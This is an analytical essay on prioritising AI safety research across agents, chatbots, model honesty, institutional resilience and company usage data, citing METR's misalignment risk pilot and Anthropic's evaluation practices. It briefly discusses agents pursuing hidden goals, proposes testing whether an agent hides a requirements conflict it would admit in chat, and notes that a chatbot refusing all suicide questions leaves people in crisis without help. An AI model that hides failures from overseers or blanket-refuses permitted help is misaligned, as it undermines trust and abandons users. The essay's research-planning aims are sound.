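Research takes time, so a project that starts now should suit the way people will use AI when the project ends. In the invented example, suppose agent use doubles every year for three years while chat use grows by 20% a year. Agents' share of the harm rises from 50% to 82% if each use stays as risky as it is now, but falls to 37% if the risk of each agent use halves every year and the risk of each chat use stays the same. A funder therefore has to forecast how risky each use will be as well as how much demand will grow.

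Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year ago, so a year-long study now describes models that are much further out of date by the time it appears. This has already happened to the trials of medical advice and laboratory work described in the last section.

Findings about people should last longer than findings about a particular model. Patients will probably still leave out important symptoms when they describe an illness to next year's chatbot. Studies of people are also hard to speed up. Researchers can run a thousand agents overnight, but learning how five years of chatbot use affects a teenager takes five years. That is a reason to start some long studies of chat early, even if agents turn out to need more of the total effort.

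### The case for agents first

Some researchers would concentrate safety work on agents because agents can do severe damage before anyone can stop them. METR's work comes close to this position. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues also see highly capable agents as a potential source of catastrophe.

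Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to the emphasis on autonomy. It sees little evidence that agents act of their own volition, and points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. A criminal could use a chatbot's instructions or an obedient agent. This is a good argument against studying only agents with hidden goals, but a weaker one against limiting agents' access. An agent without access to a payment system can't empty an account, whether the cause would be a bug, an intruder or a goal of its own.

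Testing needs to cover the whole agent because, as Staufer and colleagues note, safety-critical behaviour emerges from an agent's planning, tools and memory as well as the model. Long tasks and teams of agents deserve particular attention, for the reasons given in the last section.

The tests themselves can be dangerous. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations with internet access after incidents of its own. Well-isolated test environments for agents are therefore worth funding too.

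Testing works for common failures but not for very rare ones. If an agent completes 3,000 runs without a serious failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, provided the runs resemble real use. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, as in the invented example, they would need about three billion clean runs. For rare disasters, developers have to limit the damage in advance, with narrow permissions, reliable ways to stop an agent and records that investigators can trust. Some of this work is fairly basic, as Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents.

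### The case for chat

Strauss and colleagues argue that research neglects the ways ordinary people encounter AI. They blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that stresses unlikely but catastrophic events. The commercial explanation is plausible, since a company gains little by publishing evidence that its product makes people dependent. But a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a lot of research, so a low number of papers on everyday harms doesn't prove that those harms get too little attention.

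The better argument for studying chat is that some important questions about it are still open and would be cheap to answer. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, flattery lowered satisfaction with social life by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. If scores have a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, a trial would need a little over 600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If two in five dropped out over a year, it would need to recruit a little over 1,000 per group. A government or a large foundation could easily afford a year-long trial of that size, which would show whether the effect grows, fades or stays the same.

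Chatbot tests also need to resemble real conversations. Ryan reports that Anthropic warns a model may handle the first message well but respond badly by the fifth. Anthropic also advises against judging safety by refusals alone. A chatbot that refused every question about suicide would score well on such a test but leave a person in crisis without help.

A trial should be large enough to report separate results for people who ask for emotional support, because they are more often in severe distress. The benefits of chatbots may outweigh a loss of a fifth of a point on average, but that may not hold for this group.

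### Work on the model itself

A third position is that researchers should work first on honesty and values, because the same model often both answers questions and acts. The leading companies come closest to this in practice, since much of their published safety research concerns alignment. A model that reports its uncertainty about a rash should also be more likely to report that its code failed a test. Staufer and colleagues report that nearly all the agents they studied relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so evaluators can learn a lot by studying only a few models.

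If chat and agents cause equal harm, work that helps with both prevents more harm than specialised work as long as it is more than half as effective in each area as the specialised work is in one. In the invented example, where chat and agents each cause $20 million of harm a week, better honesty that prevents 6% of the harm from both would save $2.4 million a week. A project that prevents 10% of the harm from agents alone would save $2 million.

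Two things count against putting most new money here. Companies already spend heavily on alignment, so an additional outside researcher may add little. Honest models also don't solve every safety problem. The sepsis software in the last section was worse when a team of agents built it, even with the same model, and an honest chatbot can still become a lonely person's only company.

But the METR review gives a reason to do more. If the risk from Anthropic's models is low mainly because they can't yet do enough damage, alignment methods will have to improve before the models become more capable. Outsiders can help by testing whether models are as honest when they act as when they answer questions. For example, they could ask a model in chat whether a set of conflicting requirements can be met, then give an agent running on the same model the job of meeting them, and see whether it reports the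 conflict or hides it.

### Preparing for failures

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means that hospitals, banks and other institutions can withstand and recover from failures. The Breakthrough Journal essay takes a similar position, arguing that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that useful measures are readily available.

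Resilience is attractive to fund because a funder doesn't have to know how people will use AI. Good backups help a clinic whether an agent deleted its records or a criminal did so with a chatbot's advice. Banks can delay unusual payments, software firms can fix flaws faster, and hospitals can practise working without their computers. Singapore's updated guidance warns that staff may forget how to carry out critical processes by hand if agents take over entry-level work, so the need for practice will grow as organisations delegate more to agents.

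Resilience helps less against harms that nobody notices, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, or harms that no institution can reverse, such as a pandemic. Much of the work also falls to people who run hospitals and payment systems, not to AI researchers. AI safety funding could still pay for realistic exercises that show those people what to prepare for.

### Usage data that overseers lack

The arguments for focusing safety work on agents, on chat or on the model itself all depend on guesses about how people use AI. Companies could replace these guesses with usage figures.

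| Missing data | What overseers could learn | Who could publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks by permission: reading, editing files, sending messages, paying | How much use could cause direct harm | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft |
| How often people overrule agents, and how long they take to approve | Whether human approval works | Firms that deploy agents, and their suppliers |
| Incidents and near-misses per million tasks, with prompt injection listed separately | How often agents fail, and why | Agent developers |
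| The same people's use of chat and agents over a year or more | Whether agents replace chat, and who becomes dependent | Chatbot companies |
| Agent use inside AI companies | How large the least visible use has become | AI developers |

Companies could publish much of this as totals, without revealing any individual's conversations. For questions that need more detail, Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of access. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would also need some protection from lawsuits over what they disclose, much as banks have when they report suspicious payments.

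AI companies have begun to give some outsiders information that isn't public, as the four companies in METR's pilot did. METR (2026) argues that, for misalignment risks, assessing a company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. Regular assessments would cover the months when staff use a model that customers haven't seen.

Anthropic has since agreed to give six METR researchers the same access as employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes this but objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He compares them with the teams of examiners who work inside large banks. Access also doesn't guarantee that researchers can publish what they find. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating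 AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how much METR could publish of its more detailed estimates of the company's acceleration.

Voluntary reporting is unlikely to fill the table. The October practices advise developers to notify the government of incidents but don't require it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. California's reports on crisis notifications will be compulsory and could become a model for reporting on agents. But if one operator reports 10,000 notifications and another reports 1,000, nobody can tell which chatbot is safer without knowing how many people use each and how many of them were in crisis.
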